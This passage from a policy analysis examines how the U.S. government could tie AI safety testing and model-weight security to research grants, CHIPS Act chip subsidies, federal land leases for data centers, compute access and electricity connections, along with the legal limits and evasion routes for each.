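Publishing a report that explains exactly how evaluators got the model to design a toxin could help someone else do the same. The agency could require a full report for its own staff and a public summary that leaves out the method.

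A grant condition that requires a university to keep model weights private would prevent the most serious harm, because the university cannot retrieve weights once other people have copied them. Taking back the grant money would punish the release without undoing it. But the privacy condition also restricts publication, so it carries the greatest legal risk.

It is unclear whether the First Amendment protects model weights. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that it protects software source code, because programmers use code to exchange ideas. People cannot read weights in the same way, and weights are mainly used to run a model. But researchers also share weights so that others can study them and check published results.

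The government would rely on *Rust*, arguing that it had chosen to fund a model that stays private. The university could answer with a 1991 case in which NIH had offered Stanford a contract for research on an artificial heart. A clause in the contract required NIH's approval before researchers published preliminary results. A federal judge in Washington, D.C., held the clause unconstitutional. He thought *Rust* did not justify the clause because it restricted the researchers themselves and not only the project. He also thought its standard for blocking publication was too vague. A trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, but the facts of this case are close to those of a rule on releasing model weights.

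A narrow rule would have a better chance of surviving a free speech challenge. The agency could let the university release the weights unless the model scored above a published limit on a named test, and it could promise a decision within 30 days. The researchers could still publish their methods, results and disagreement with the agency. A ban on releasing "potentially harmful" weights without permission would look much more like the clause in the Stanford contract.

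The same ban on the company's model would be very hard to defend. The government would be restricting the release of something it had not paid for, and the university could not avoid the restriction by keeping its work separate, as the clinics in *Rust* could. To prevent that release, Congress would need a law that applied directly to dangerous models, and the law would still have to satisfy the First Amendment.

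Even under the narrow rule, the burden on a university could outweigh the benefits of the grant. Export rules exempt fundamental research, but generally only when researchers intend to publish and have not accepted limits on publication for security reasons. A laboratory that agreed to keep weights private might lose the exemption for that technology, and could then need a license before some of its foreign students worked on it. A university with many foreign students might refuse the grant. The agency could reduce this burden by applying the limit only to models that fail the test, and by settling the export question with the Commerce Department before making the award.

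## Compute subsidies and support for data centers

The leading AI developers need computing power far more than research grants, and the federal government supports it through subsidies for chip factories, land for data centers, loans and tax breaks. The chip subsidies have the longest record, which shows that a government can demand a lot from the companies it pays and can quickly drop those demands.

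### The CHIPS Act awards

The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for companies that build or expand chip factories in the United States. The country's share of world chip-making capacity had fallen from about 37 percent in 1990 to about 10 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). By mid-July 2026 the Commerce Department had awarded about $31.7 billion in direct funding to 24 companies, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026).

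Most of the companies receive their money in stages. Each award lists milestones, such as installing equipment or reaching a minimum level of production, and Commerce pays once the company proves it has met one, which reduces the need to recover money later. A company that misses a milestone's due date loses that payment. If it misses the clawback date, a later deadline for the whole project, Commerce may demand back what it has already paid. By April 2026, Commerce had paid eleven companies for 24 milestones, all completed by their due dates.

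Other terms had less to do with making chips. Congress required recipients to invest in their workers and local communities, and the Commerce Department negotiated more terms. By July 2025, 27 of 40 projects had agreements to share unusually high profits with the government. Intel, which won almost $7.9 billion, also agreed to avoid most stock buybacks for five years, work closely with unions and expand childcare, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren for the Senate Banking Committee (2025).

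### The limits on China

Congress wrote two of the conditions into the law itself, to keep the subsidies from helping rival countries. NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains how they work. (NIST is the part of Commerce that runs the program.)

For ten years after an award, a recipient may not significantly expand chip production in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. It may not build a new factory there, except in some cases for older types of chip that mainly serve the local market. An existing factory may increase the number of silicon wafers it processes a year by up to 5 percent over the ten years, or 10 percent if it makes older chips. If a recipient exceeds these limits, Commerce can take back the whole award.

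The other condition prohibits joint research and licensing deals with certain foreign entities, including companies controlled by the Chinese government, if the technology raises national security concerns. NIST notes that this can be stricter than export law.

Both conditions apply to conduct that the subsidy does not pay for. A recipient that expands its factory in China can lose its American award even if it financed the factory entirely from its own profits. Commerce can also extend the research ban to companies under the same ownership and recover the money if one of them breaks it, which keeps a recipient from avoiding the ban through a parent company or subsidiary.

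An AI condition could copy much of this design. The amount of computing used to train a model can be counted, as wafers can, so a recipient could promise that for ten years neither it nor its affiliates would release any model above a stated computing threshold without an outside test. The quality of that test would be harder to measure than a chip company's expansion, because evaluators can disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

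### What Commerce later gave up

In March 2025 President Trump called on Congress to scrap the CHIPS Act, and his administration began renegotiating the awards. By April 2026 the Commerce Department had amended its agreements with 14 companies. It changed the workforce terms for nine of them, including by removing childcare requirements. It also dropped profit sharing for two projects and revised it for a third.

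Intel's agreement changed the most. In August 2025 the government took 9.9 percent of the company's shares, then worth $8.9 billion, in exchange for money that Congress had provided as subsidies. The Commerce Department removed the remaining milestones from Intel's six projects and agreed to treat the projects as complete once Intel had spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs, an amount it had already reached. Intel said the deal would also end the clawback and profit-sharing terms on $2.2 billion it had received earlier.

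Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the securities regulator, lists the conditions that remained on its federal award. Intel cannot expand freely in China, do restricted research with certain foreign entities, or spend the award on dividends or buybacks. The Commerce Department can demand repayment if Intel breaks these rules. Warren's claim that Trump had given Intel billions "with no meaningful strings attached" therefore goes too far.

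Most of the conditions that survived were ones Congress had written into the law. Commerce had negotiated the milestones, the profit sharing and the childcare terms, so a later Commerce Department could negotiate them away. Nobody was likely to sue, since Intel was glad to be free of them and outsiders can rarely enforce a funding condition. An AI safety condition that existed only in an agency's agreement with a developer would be as easy to remove.

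Recipients cannot count on the government to keep its side of the agreement either. The Commerce Department awarded $7.4 billion to Natcast, a nonprofit, to run a national chip research center. In August 2025 the department declared the agreement void, arguing that the government had set up Natcast illegally, and the nonprofit soon laid off all its staff. An AI developer would be reluctant to build expensive security in return for five years of computing time if a new administration might cancel the deal in the second year.

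Several newer awards require companies to give the government stock. A large shareholder can in principle influence how a company behaves, but the government has no seat on Intel's board and has agreed to vote with the board on most matters. If the government took shares in an AI developer on the same terms, it would profit from the company's growth but have no say over how the company tested its models.

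### Whether the chip companies needed the money

The awards gave Commerce real leverage, though less than their size would lead one to expect. Samsung and TSMC, the Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers, both postponed factories while waiting for their awards, and TSMC gave uncertainty about the money as one reason. Customer demand mattered at least as much. Intel delayed the opening of its Ohio factory from 2026 to 2030, citing market demand, and TSMC moved a factory in Arizona forward because its AI customers wanted more chips.

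Companies that build chip factories can also claim a tax credit, now 35 percent of their qualifying costs. Samsung expected to invest $37 billion in Texas and received an award of about $4.7 billion. If all $37 billion qualified, the credit would be worth almost $13 billion. Congress attached a similar ten-year limit on expansion in China to the credit, so a tax break can carry a condition on conduct if the statute includes one.

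The Commerce Department has been trying to shrink its share of each project. In June 2025 Secretary Howard Lutnick said that 4 percent or less of a project's value seemed more appropriate. TSMC and Micron, an American maker of memory chips, brought their subsidies below that share by promising to invest more. This gives the public more factory investment for each dollar, but a company that receives 4 percent of its costs has less reason to accept a burdensome condition than one that receives 13 percent.

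Chipmakers do not train the models that worry safety advocates, so conditions on a federal award for a chip factory could at most govern what the factory makes and whom it supplies. A requirement to test models has to apply to the developer or the data center where the model runs.

### The order that tied federal land to model testing

On January 14, 2025, six days before he left office, President Biden issued Executive Order 14141, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). It told the Defense and Energy departments to look for at least three sites each where companies could build data centers capable of training the most advanced models. The companies would own the data centers, pay market rent, and cover all construction and eventual removal costs. In return they would get suitable land and a chance to finish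 the permits quickly, with the aim of running at full capacity by the end of 2027.

The departments were to write these terms into the leases, as far as their legal authority allowed:

- Companies had to meet federal standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security, which explicitly covered model weights.
- Owners and operators had to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, a testing body within NIST, to help it evaluate models for national security and other significant risks.
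- They had to work with the government on regular assessments of what their models meant for national security.
- They had to report their investors, and exclude any that the departments rejected on security grounds.

The testing agreement covered any model that a company developed, acquired, modified, ran or stored at the site. A model trained on private land was therefore covered if the developer ran it on the federal site, but a developer could avoid testing of its riskiest model by keeping that model off the site. The order set no score that a model had to meet and did not require a company to delay a release if the evaluators found something dangerous.

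The legal basis was stronger than for the broadband condition, at least on military land. The statute on military leases lets a secretary set terms that promote the national defense or the public interest. Requiring a data center on an Army base to protect the weights of a powerful model fits that language well.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on July 23, 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) said the order would have "saddled" data centers on federal land with "pages of DEI and climate requirements". The order did ask companies to match their electricity use, hour by hour, with new clean power, and it favored bidders with high labor standards. The revocation also ended the order's security and testing terms. The Energy Department did not ask for bids until September, so its leases never included them.

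### What federal support requires now

Trump's replacement order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), offers companies more than Biden's did. It directs Commerce to start a program of financial support for large data centers and their power supplies, which could include loans, grants, tax incentives and promises to buy what a project produces. It also opens federal land to these projects. It does not require companies to test models or protect their weights.

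The Energy Department chose sites in Idaho, Tennessee, South Carolina and Kentucky for AI data centers. Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power* describes the terms, which resemble those of an ordinary commercial lease. The developer takes the land "as is, where is", builds and runs the data center at its own expense, arranges its own grid connection and takes everything down when the lease ends. The department compares bids on technical readiness, finances and plans for getting permits.

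The results have been mixed. In July 2026 the department chose Amentum, an engineering contractor, to negotiate a lease at its Savannah River site in South Carolina for a data center with 2 gigawatts of its own power (World Nuclear News, *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project*, 2026). That month it also announced a data center campus at its former uranium plant in Paducah, Kentucky, valued at $100 billion in Tamborrino's *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky* (2026). In Tennessee the department asked for proposals and then stopped accepting them, according to Pounds's *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*.

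Amentum does not develop leading AI models, so another company would probably use the computers it installs. The lease would therefore need to require Amentum to pass any safety condition on to its tenants.

In November 2026 the Army offered land at nine bases for AI data centers, on condition that each developer be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails, according to *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* (Udinmwen, 2026). If developers accept this expensive condition, they must want the land a good deal, and the Army could probably have required them to secure their model weights as well.

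Tax breaks are worth far more to the biggest companies than land is. Yau, Haugen and colleagues (2026), in *AI First*, estimate that Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet together avoided $50 billion in federal taxes in 2025. Their think tank campaigns against the data center boom, and the figure covers all lawful tax breaks, including many unrelated to AI. Even so, by their estimate the three companies saved more in one year than Congress set aside for chip factories in the whole CHIPS program.

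Congress would have to enact any safety condition on a tax break. For example, it could let a company deduct the full cost of AI equipment immediately only if an outside evaluator had tested the models trained on that equipment. A company that broke the condition would have to pay the tax it had avoided. The condition would have little immediate effect on a developer that is losing money, because that developer owes little income tax.

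### Public computers in Europe and California

A government that owns the computers can set terms more simply, because it decides who may use them. The European Union's AI factories offer researchers and companies time on publicly funded supercomputers, free of charge for many small firms. Users must generally be based in the EU or a partner country. The EU also plans "gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced chips, that private companies would help finance and run.

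The EU has less need than the United States to put safety duties into the access terms for publicly funded computers. Its AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks, secure their models and report serious incidents, whether or not they use those computers.

Britain's AI Research Resource includes the supercomputers Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. Researchers apply for computing time by describing their project. The government has also given its AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities, priority access. This lets the government use public computers for safety research without having to negotiate for it with other users.

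CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to support safe, ethical and equitable AI in California, is still a plan. A 2025 state law, SB 53, called for a group of experts to design it and report by January 1, 2027. The same law sets safety duties for the largest AI developers, which apply whether or not they use CalCompute.

Public computing centers could enforce safety conditions more easily than grant agencies can. If a user skips a required test, the center can suspend the account the same day. It could also keep a newly trained model on its own machines until the user finishes testing, so nobody has to recover the weights later. A university might challenge a long delay as a restriction on publishing its research.

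### Conditions and the speed of building

The AI Now Institute's *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* is the most detailed American proposal for conditions on data center support. The institute would prefer to repeal the subsidies, but it lists what Congress should require if they continue. Companies would have to pay all the costs of serving their data centers, use renewable power at all hours, hire local staff, obey state and local rules, and report monthly on energy and water. They could not buy back their own stock or pay any executive more than $5 million a year.

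The AI Now Institute wants data centers on federal land to be publicly owned and open only to public research, excluding weapons work and immigration enforcement. Its *Reassert Congressional Authority over White House AI Executive Order Overreach* points out that Congress could also attach conditions to the financial support in Trump's order, because the program needs money that only Congress can provide.

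None of these conditions deals with dangerous capabilities or the security of model weights, but the enforcement terms would suit an AI safety condition well. The institute noticed that many CHIPS conditions were not binding and disappeared, so it wants automatic clawbacks in proportion to the violation. A company's own statement would not count as proof of compliance. Limits and penalties would apply to the parent company and all its subsidiaries together.

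The main objection is that conditions slow construction while the United States is competing with China. The CHIPS Act's rollout gives this objection some support. Commerce announced its first preliminary agreement 16 months after the law passed and its first final award nine months later. One applicant said the process had "taken much longer and been more complicated than expected". The Congressional Research Service suggests Congress could speed up reviews by cutting the number of criteria, though it warns this might reduce accountability.

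But the companies also blamed shortages of skilled workers, weak demand and environmental reviews, so the conditions explain only part of the delays. Conditions also differ in when they take effect. A developer must find renewable power and win local approval before its data center can open, whereas a requirement to test models applies once the computers are running. Requirements to secure model weights fall in between, because designing a secure building costs less than rebuilding one.

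Every condition also uses up some of the government's leverage. If federal support is worth $50 million to a company and the labor, energy and reporting rules cost it $45 million, adding $10 million of safety testing would lead it to turn down the whole package. Someone who cares most about AI safety therefore has a reason to limit the other demands. The AI Now Institute might not mind if companies refused, since it wants fewer data centers, but the government would lose this way of influencing how those companies test their models.

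### What $100 million would buy

Suppose the government offers Anthropic $100 million of computing time on the condition that outside evaluators test every new model before release. According to a securities filing that Fortune reported on in November 2026, Anthropic had $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

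The offer equals about 0.6 percent of that quarter's revenue, or roughly 13 hours of sales, and about 0.01 percent of the spending commitments. Because those commitments cover a number of years, a fairer comparison might be a grant of $100 million every year for ten years, which would still be only 0.1 percent of them.

Anthropic would also have to consider the cost of compliance. If the testing delayed a major release and each day of delay cost $25 million in sales, the $100 million grant would cover four days. If Anthropic already planned to run the same tests, accepting would cost it almost nothing, but the government would be paying for tests the company would have run anyway. The condition changes the company's behavior only if it requires something the company would not otherwise do, and $100 million is probably too little for that.

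The government would need almost $36 billion to pay for 4 percent of Anthropic's commitments, the share Lutnick suggested for chip factories. That is about as much as the CHIPS program had available for all its factory awards.

Now suppose the government divides the $100 million among 25 university laboratories and five startups. Each laboratory has a budget of $4 million a year and receives $2 million of computing time. Each startup spends $40 million a year and receives $10 million. Testing models and securing their weights costs a laboratory $300,000 and a startup $3 million.

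The laboratory gains $1.7 million by accepting, which is more than 40 percent of its budget. The startup gains $7 million, so it would refuse only if it expected testing to cost it more than that in lost sales, perhaps because a rival was about to launch a similar product. These gains are somewhat overstated, because computing time is worth less than cash to a recipient that would not have bought so much of it. Both would still gain if the computing time were worth half as much to them.

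A compute subsidy could change the safety practices of universities, nonprofits and young companies. Few of them train the most capable general-purpose models, but some build specialized models that could be dangerous, and a small developer that publishes its model's weights can spread a dangerous ability as widely as a large developer can. Companies that build data centers for others may also need federal land or loans badly enough to accept conditions, and could pass those conditions on to the developers who rent their computers.

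To influence the leading developers, the government would need to offer much more than a compute grant, such as the tax breaks that save the biggest technology companies billions of dollars a year. It would also have more leverage if one of the developers ran into financial trouble. Intel gave the government a tenth of its shares after its stock fell 60 percent in a year. Anthropic has committed to spend about 13 times its current annualized revenue, and if its sales stopped growing, a federal loan guarantee could be worth tens of billions of dollars to it. Officials arranging a rescue in a few weeks might ask for stock, as they did with Intel, instead of safety conditions. Congress could prevent that by passing a law beforehand that requires any company seeking a guarantee to accept the safety conditions.

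## Access to electricity

A data center earns nothing until it has power, so control over electricity could give a government far more leverage over a leading AI developer than an offer of computing time. Suppose a new 500-megawatt data center would bring in $15 million a day, and a regulator wants safety tests that cost $30 million a year. The tests would cost the developer two days of sales a year, while waiting an extra year for power somewhere else would cost it about $5.5 billion in sales.

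Power is also scarce. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, expects its peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 of them. Texas is considering connection requests for 474 gigawatts, more than five times its grid's record demand, though some of these projects will never go ahead.

The obstacle to attaching AI safety conditions to electricity is legal authority. Most data centers buy power from a utility and take no government money for it, so a safety condition on that power would work more like a license than a funding condition. The law also limits the reasons for which officials can refuse or delay a connection.

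### Who can refuse

Suppose a company wants to build a 300-megawatt data center in Ohio. It needs four things:

1. A contract with a utility. State law determines which companies may sell it power. A utility generally has to serve customers in its territory, so it can demand deposits and minimum payments but can seldom refuse outright. The company also needs permission to build, which state and local governments control. They can consider land use, noise and water.
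2. A connection study. The owner of the high-voltage lines works out whether the grid can carry the extra load and what new equipment it would need. The study covers engineering questions, such as whether the voltage will stay stable if the data center suddenly switches off.
3. State approval of the rates. A state commission decides whether the price is fair to the data center and to other customers, who might otherwise pay for lines built to serve it.
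4. Compliance with federal rules. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates the interstate grid. It does not approve individual data centers, but it reviews each grid operator's rulebook, called a tariff. Its terms must be "just and reasonable" and must not unduly discriminate between customers.

In its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), FERC claims exclusive authority over how grid companies study large new customers. The states keep control over the terms of retail sales, who may sell power, and where a data center can go.

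Even a grid operator may lack clear power to refuse large customers. PJM's independent market monitor asked FERC to establish that PJM could reject them, but FERC denied the complaint, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies IMM Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads*. FERC said it was considering the same issues in other cases.

### What "public interest" means to a power regulator

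In *NAACP v. FPC* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected an argument like the claim that FERC can act to prevent an AI disaster because doing so is in the public interest. The laws that FERC administers refer repeatedly to the public interest.

In 1972 the civil rights organization NAACP and several other groups asked the Federal Power Commission, FERC's predecessor, to ban job discrimination by the companies it regulated. Their proposed rule would have required affirmative action programs and let workers bring complaints to the commission. The commission replied that it had no authority to adopt the rule.

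Justice Stewart, writing for the Court with no dissents, accepted that ending discrimination was an important national goal and that Congress could have given that task to the commission, but found that it had not. He wrote that the words "public interest" in a regulatory law are "not a broad license to promote the general public welfare". They take their meaning from the purposes of that law, and the main purpose of the power and gas laws was to provide plentiful energy at reasonable prices.

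The Court still let the commission consider discrimination in one way, through its duty to keep utilities from charging customers for illegal or unnecessary costs. If a court ordered a utility to give back pay to workers it had discriminated against, the utility would be paying twice for work done once, and the commission should keep the second payment out of the utility's rates. This applied only to costs that a court or agency had measured. Justice Powell added that other costs, such as those of boycotts or low morale among minority workers, were too speculative to count.

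In a footnote to its opinion, the court explained why the Federal Communications Commission could regulate hiring by broadcasters. The agency had to ensure that programs reflected the tastes and views of minority groups, and a station's hiring could affect what it broadcast. Nobody had argued that a utility's hiring similarly affected the supply of energy.

AI safety testing looks much more like hiring at a utility than hiring at a television station, because a data center draws the same electricity whether or not anyone has tested its models. FERC would also be one step further from the conduct it wanted to change, because the commission regulated the companies in the 1976 case, whereas an AI developer is usually a utility's customer or a tenant of that customer.

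FERC could try to use the opening for costs to justify an AI safety condition. Suppose an untested model causes a disaster, the government shuts the model down, and its data center closes with $200 million still owed on new power lines. Other customers might have to pay for those lines, and preventing that is part of FERC's job. But FERC could do so by making the data center promise to pay for the lines even if it closes, which would also protect customers from an ordinary bankruptcy. The risk of a disaster is also as hard to put a dollar figure on as Powell's boycotts.

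A better argument is based on the reliability of the grid, since a model that is good at hacking could help someone attack power plants. FERC already oversees cybersecurity standards for the companies that run the grid, and it could probably require them to test AI systems before using them to control equipment. It would have a weaker case for requiring tests of every developer's models, because a hacker can use a model trained in another state or country. If the risk of an attack were enough to give FERC authority over AI developers, it would also give FERC authority over every company whose software might help a hacker.

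The ban on undue discrimination creates a further problem. Two data centers of the same size in the same town place the same burden on the grid. If FERC let a utility connect only the one whose models had passed a test, it would be treating similar customers differently for a reason unrelated to electricity.

The 1976 decision does not control state commissions, which get their authority from state law. But those laws usually concern prices and reliable service, so a commission that demanded safety tests without new legislation would probably face a similar challenge in state court.

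### Conditions that large users already accept

Texas has gone furthest in setting conditions for data centers. FERC does not regulate power sales on the state's main grid, which the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs. Under Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law, new customers that need 75 megawatts or more must pay at least $100,000 for a connection study. Large customers that do not provide critical services must also accept power cuts before or during the blackouts that ERCOT orders when supply runs short. Counsel Stack's *Large Load Demand Management Service* (2026) reproduces a section of the law that requires utilities to arrange any equipment needed for those cuts before they connect the customer.

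The first major test of the law came in July 2026. Crusoe, a data center company working with Google, wanted to build a 260-megawatt AI data center beside a 265.5-megawatt wind farm. According to White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026), Crusoe already had a second data center at the same connection point. ERCOT wanted both data centers to shut down within 30 minutes in an emergency, a total of 525.5 megawatts, or about twice what the wind farm could produce.

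The companies called this double-counting. The state commission answered that if only one data center shut down, the other would use the wind farm's power and none would reach the public. Crusoe also warned that sudden shutdowns could damage its servers and destroy data. The commission replied that the company had voluntarily accepted that risk for a faster connection.

Two features of the Texas decision would suit an AI safety condition. The terms attach to the site and bind later owners, so the company could not avoid them by selling the data center to an affiliate. The penalty is also immediate, because ERCOT can have the data center disconnected, whereas an agency that wants to recover a grant may have to sue.

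On August 3 Governor Greg Abbott told the commission and ERCOT to audit every data center waiting for a connection and to let none proceed until the audits were finished. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) lists the information each project must provide, including its subsidies, power supply, water use, noise controls and owners. None of this information concerns AI models. ERCOT expected to finish in December, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*, and no results had appeared by early December. A letter from the governor alone thus stopped new data centers for four months in one of the industry's most important states.

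The federal rules are less settled. In October 2025 the Energy Department asked FERC to consider standard procedures for connecting large customers. On June 18, 2026 FERC ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to defend their tariffs or propose changes. It suggested rules for customers of 50 megawatts or more, including:

- an application fee that companies cannot get back, and larger commitments as the study proceeds, to discourage speculative requests
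- disclosure of similar requests the same customer has made elsewhere
- contracts that stop the cost of new lines from falling on other customers
- service designed for data centers that agree to use less power when the grid is strained

The orders apply only to the six regional operators. According to White & Case, FERC left open whether to act in the rest of the country, which includes much of the Southeast.

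PJM wanted to cut power first to large customers that had not arranged for new power plants to match their demand. In January, the White House and the governors of PJM's 13 states had called for a similar arrangement, in which new data centers would bring their own supply, accept cuts or pay for new plants. On October 9, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). A safety test would have a much weaker connection to the grid than PJM's condition, which concerned electricity supply.

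The grid operators filed proposals on November 16. PJM proposed to study large customers and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Other operators' proposals deal with flexible demand, customers that bring their own supply, and clearer costs. Like the Texas rules, the proposals protect the grid and the people who share it, but a developer could comply with all of them and still release a dangerous model.

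### Who could add a safety condition

Congress could give FERC the authority it lacked under the 1976 decision. For example, the law could bar grid companies from starting service to any new data center above 100 megawatts until a federal testing body had certified the developers that would train models there. FERC's engineers, who have no expertise in judging the tests, would only have to check for the certificate.

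If Congress were willing to pass that law, it could instead order developers to test their models wherever they train them. The advantage of tying the duty to electricity is that a developer cannot hide a 300-megawatt data center or open it without a connection. But this leaves a large gap, because data centers that already have power would not need a certificate until they expanded.

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation, sells power in Tennessee and parts of six neighboring states. Its board sets rates without approval from a state commission. Electricity from the TVA is a government benefit, so a safety term in a TVA contract would be a true funding condition.

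The TVA's founding law lets the board put terms in its power contracts that it considers necessary or desirable for carrying out the law's purposes, which include national defense, flood control and industrial development. A term requiring a developer to protect its model weights from foreign spies would fit national defense fairly well, and one requiring tests of whether its models can assist cyberattacks might too. A general duty to develop AI responsibly would be harder to defend, because courts read broad clauses in light of a law's purposes.

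The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) has some leverage over AI companies. Elon Musk's company xAI built a data center in Memphis, where the city's utility buys its power from the TVA, and the TVA's board had to approve a request for 150 megawatts in 2024. But most customers in the region buy from local utilities, so the TVA would need those utilities to pass on any safety condition. A developer could also build in another region. The president appoints the board, and President Trump removed some of its members in 2025, so a new board could drop the condition, as the Commerce Department dropped terms from its chip awards.

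Other federal suppliers, such as the Bonneville Power Administration in the Northwest, have less to offer. They mostly sell hydropower from federal dams, and the law gives publicly owned utilities and cooperatives priority.

A state legislature is not limited to the purposes of the federal power laws. It could bar utilities from serving a new data center above 75 megawatts unless the developers using it follow the state's safety rules. FERC's June order leaves retail terms and siting to the states, so the state would be acting where its authority is strong.

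A company could still argue that the state was using its utilities to regulate AI development nationwide, since a model trained in Ohio serves users everywhere. The Justice Department might also challenge the condition, because Trump's December 2025 order told it to sue over state AI laws. The state could also lose data centers, and the taxes they pay, to a neighboring state that offered power without the condition.

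Local governments can refuse a project for broader reasons than a utility can, but they seldom have expertise in AI. In September 2026 the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, in the area with the country's densest cluster of data centers, voted to pause new applications to build them. A county might reasonably negotiate over noise or traffic, but an AI developer would have little reason to accept the county's judgment about whether the developer's models were safe.

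### The proposal to halt new data centers

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the broadest proposal. The Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passed laws that met a list of requirements and expressly ended the moratorium.

One requirement is that the federal government review and approve AI products before their release. The laws would also have to prevent job losses from AI and share the industry's wealth with the public. New data centers could not raise anyone's electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and nearby communities could reject them.

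Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act in June with nine cosponsors, all Democrats. In its announcement, her office blames the lack of federal AI law for recent harms such as sexual deepfakes and higher electricity bills. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office describes the moratorium as a way "to give democracy a chance to catch up" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

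The strongest argument for the bill is that it would change what companies want from Congress. Today a developer that dislikes regulation benefits when Congress does nothing. Under the halt, that developer could not expand until Congress acted, so it would have a strong reason to support a safety law that Congress could pass.

The bill gives an individual company no way to earn permission to proceed during the halt. The halt would treat a developer that let the government test every model the same as one that tested nothing, so it would not directly reward safer conduct. The list of requirements also makes a deal harder. Even if Congress agreed on safety tests, a disagreement about union wages could prevent it from ending the halt unless it dropped other requirements from the list.

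The halt would also leave existing data centers running. The companies that own them could keep training models, while newcomers and universities competed for the remaining computing time. Because the bill covers upgrades to equipment and buildings, it might delay improvements to the physical security of model weights.

WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described the bill in March as unlikely to advance in either chamber. It will expire when this Congress ends in January 2027, but its sponsors can reintroduce it.

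### Building power plants, moving abroad and ordinary users

A developer that does not want to accept a condition on grid electricity can generate its own power. The site in the Texas wind farm case also has 933 megawatts of gas turbines under construction that will not connect to the grid. White & Case suggests that the 30-minute shutdown rule could encourage more data centers to go off the grid entirely.

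A developer's option to generate its own power limits how expensive a condition on grid access can be. Suppose a 500-megawatt data center runs at full power all year, using about 4.4 million megawatt-hours, and power from its own turbines would cost $40 more per megawatt-hour than grid power. Going off the grid would cost an extra $175 million a year. The developer would accept $30 million of testing to avoid that, but if the condition cost $300 million a year, it would buy the turbines, provided it could get them in time.

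A plant of this kind still needs government permission, because it requires an air permit and usually a gas pipeline. But air regulators consider pollution, and the 1976 decision interpreted the federal gas law as well as the power law, so FERC could not avoid that ruling through its control of the pipeline. Congress could apply a condition to data centers whatever their source of power, as the Sanders bill does.

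The movement of work abroad is a more serious problem for training than for everyday use of a model. Customers may want quick answers from a nearby data center, but nobody needs to be close to the computers that train a model. Training is therefore easier to move, and it is the work that safety tests are meant to cover.

The Sanders bill would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. No country has laws that meet all the bill's requirements, and the ban would start the day the bill passed, so it would block almost all of these exports at first. It would not remove chips that are already overseas or stop China from using chips it makes itself. The bill's findings cite the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic as open to slowing down, but both said they would want other countries to slow down as well.

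A condition based on electricity can also affect organizations that don't train AI models. FERC's suggested threshold of 50 megawatts and the Texas threshold of 75 megawatts depend on how much power a customer uses, so they cover some factories as well as data centers. The Sanders bill would cover any data center above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack, which could include one that houses a weather service's supercomputer.

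Shared data centers make the penalty harder to design. Suppose an AI developer rents 200 megawatts of a 300-megawatt site, and hospitals and payroll companies use the rest. If the developer skips a required test and the utility cuts off the site, the hospitals lose access to their records system. A better rule would require the data center's owner to suspend the developer's account, and let the utility refuse the owner more power for expansion until the owner does so.

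## Evasion and checking when companies are the recipients

A company that has accepted a funding condition still has to decide whether to honor it, and it has more ways out than a state does. It can set up subsidiaries, rent computers abroad and pay lawyers to study every definition. Suppose an AI developer takes federal money and agrees to have an outsider test each new model before release. It could avoid the tests in five ways:

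1. Refuse the money, or give it up just before releasing a model that would do badly.
2. Put the funded work in a separate company, so that only that company has made the promise.
3. Train the risky model on computers that the government did not pay for.
4. Read a definition narrowly, for example by calling a new model an "update".
5. Certify that the tests took place when they did not.

Careful drafting can deal with subsidiaries, other computers and loose definitions, but it cannot stop a company from refusing, and it does little about a company that lies unless someone checks.

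### Grove City and the separate entity

Grove City College, a private college in Pennsylvania, turned down direct federal aid to stay free of federal rules, but some of its students paid tuition with federal grants. The government asked the college to sign a promise to obey Title IX, the 1972 law against sex discrimination in federally funded education. The college refused, and the government moved to cut off the students' grants, although nobody had accused the college of discriminating.

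In *Grove City College v. Bell* (1984), the Supreme Court held that students' federal grants counted as aid to the college, so it had to sign an assurance that it complied with Title IX or lose the grants. But Title IX covers a "program or activity" that receives federal money, and the Court decided that the program was only the college's financial aid operation. On that reading, a university could take federal money in one department and discriminate by sex in another without violating Title IX.

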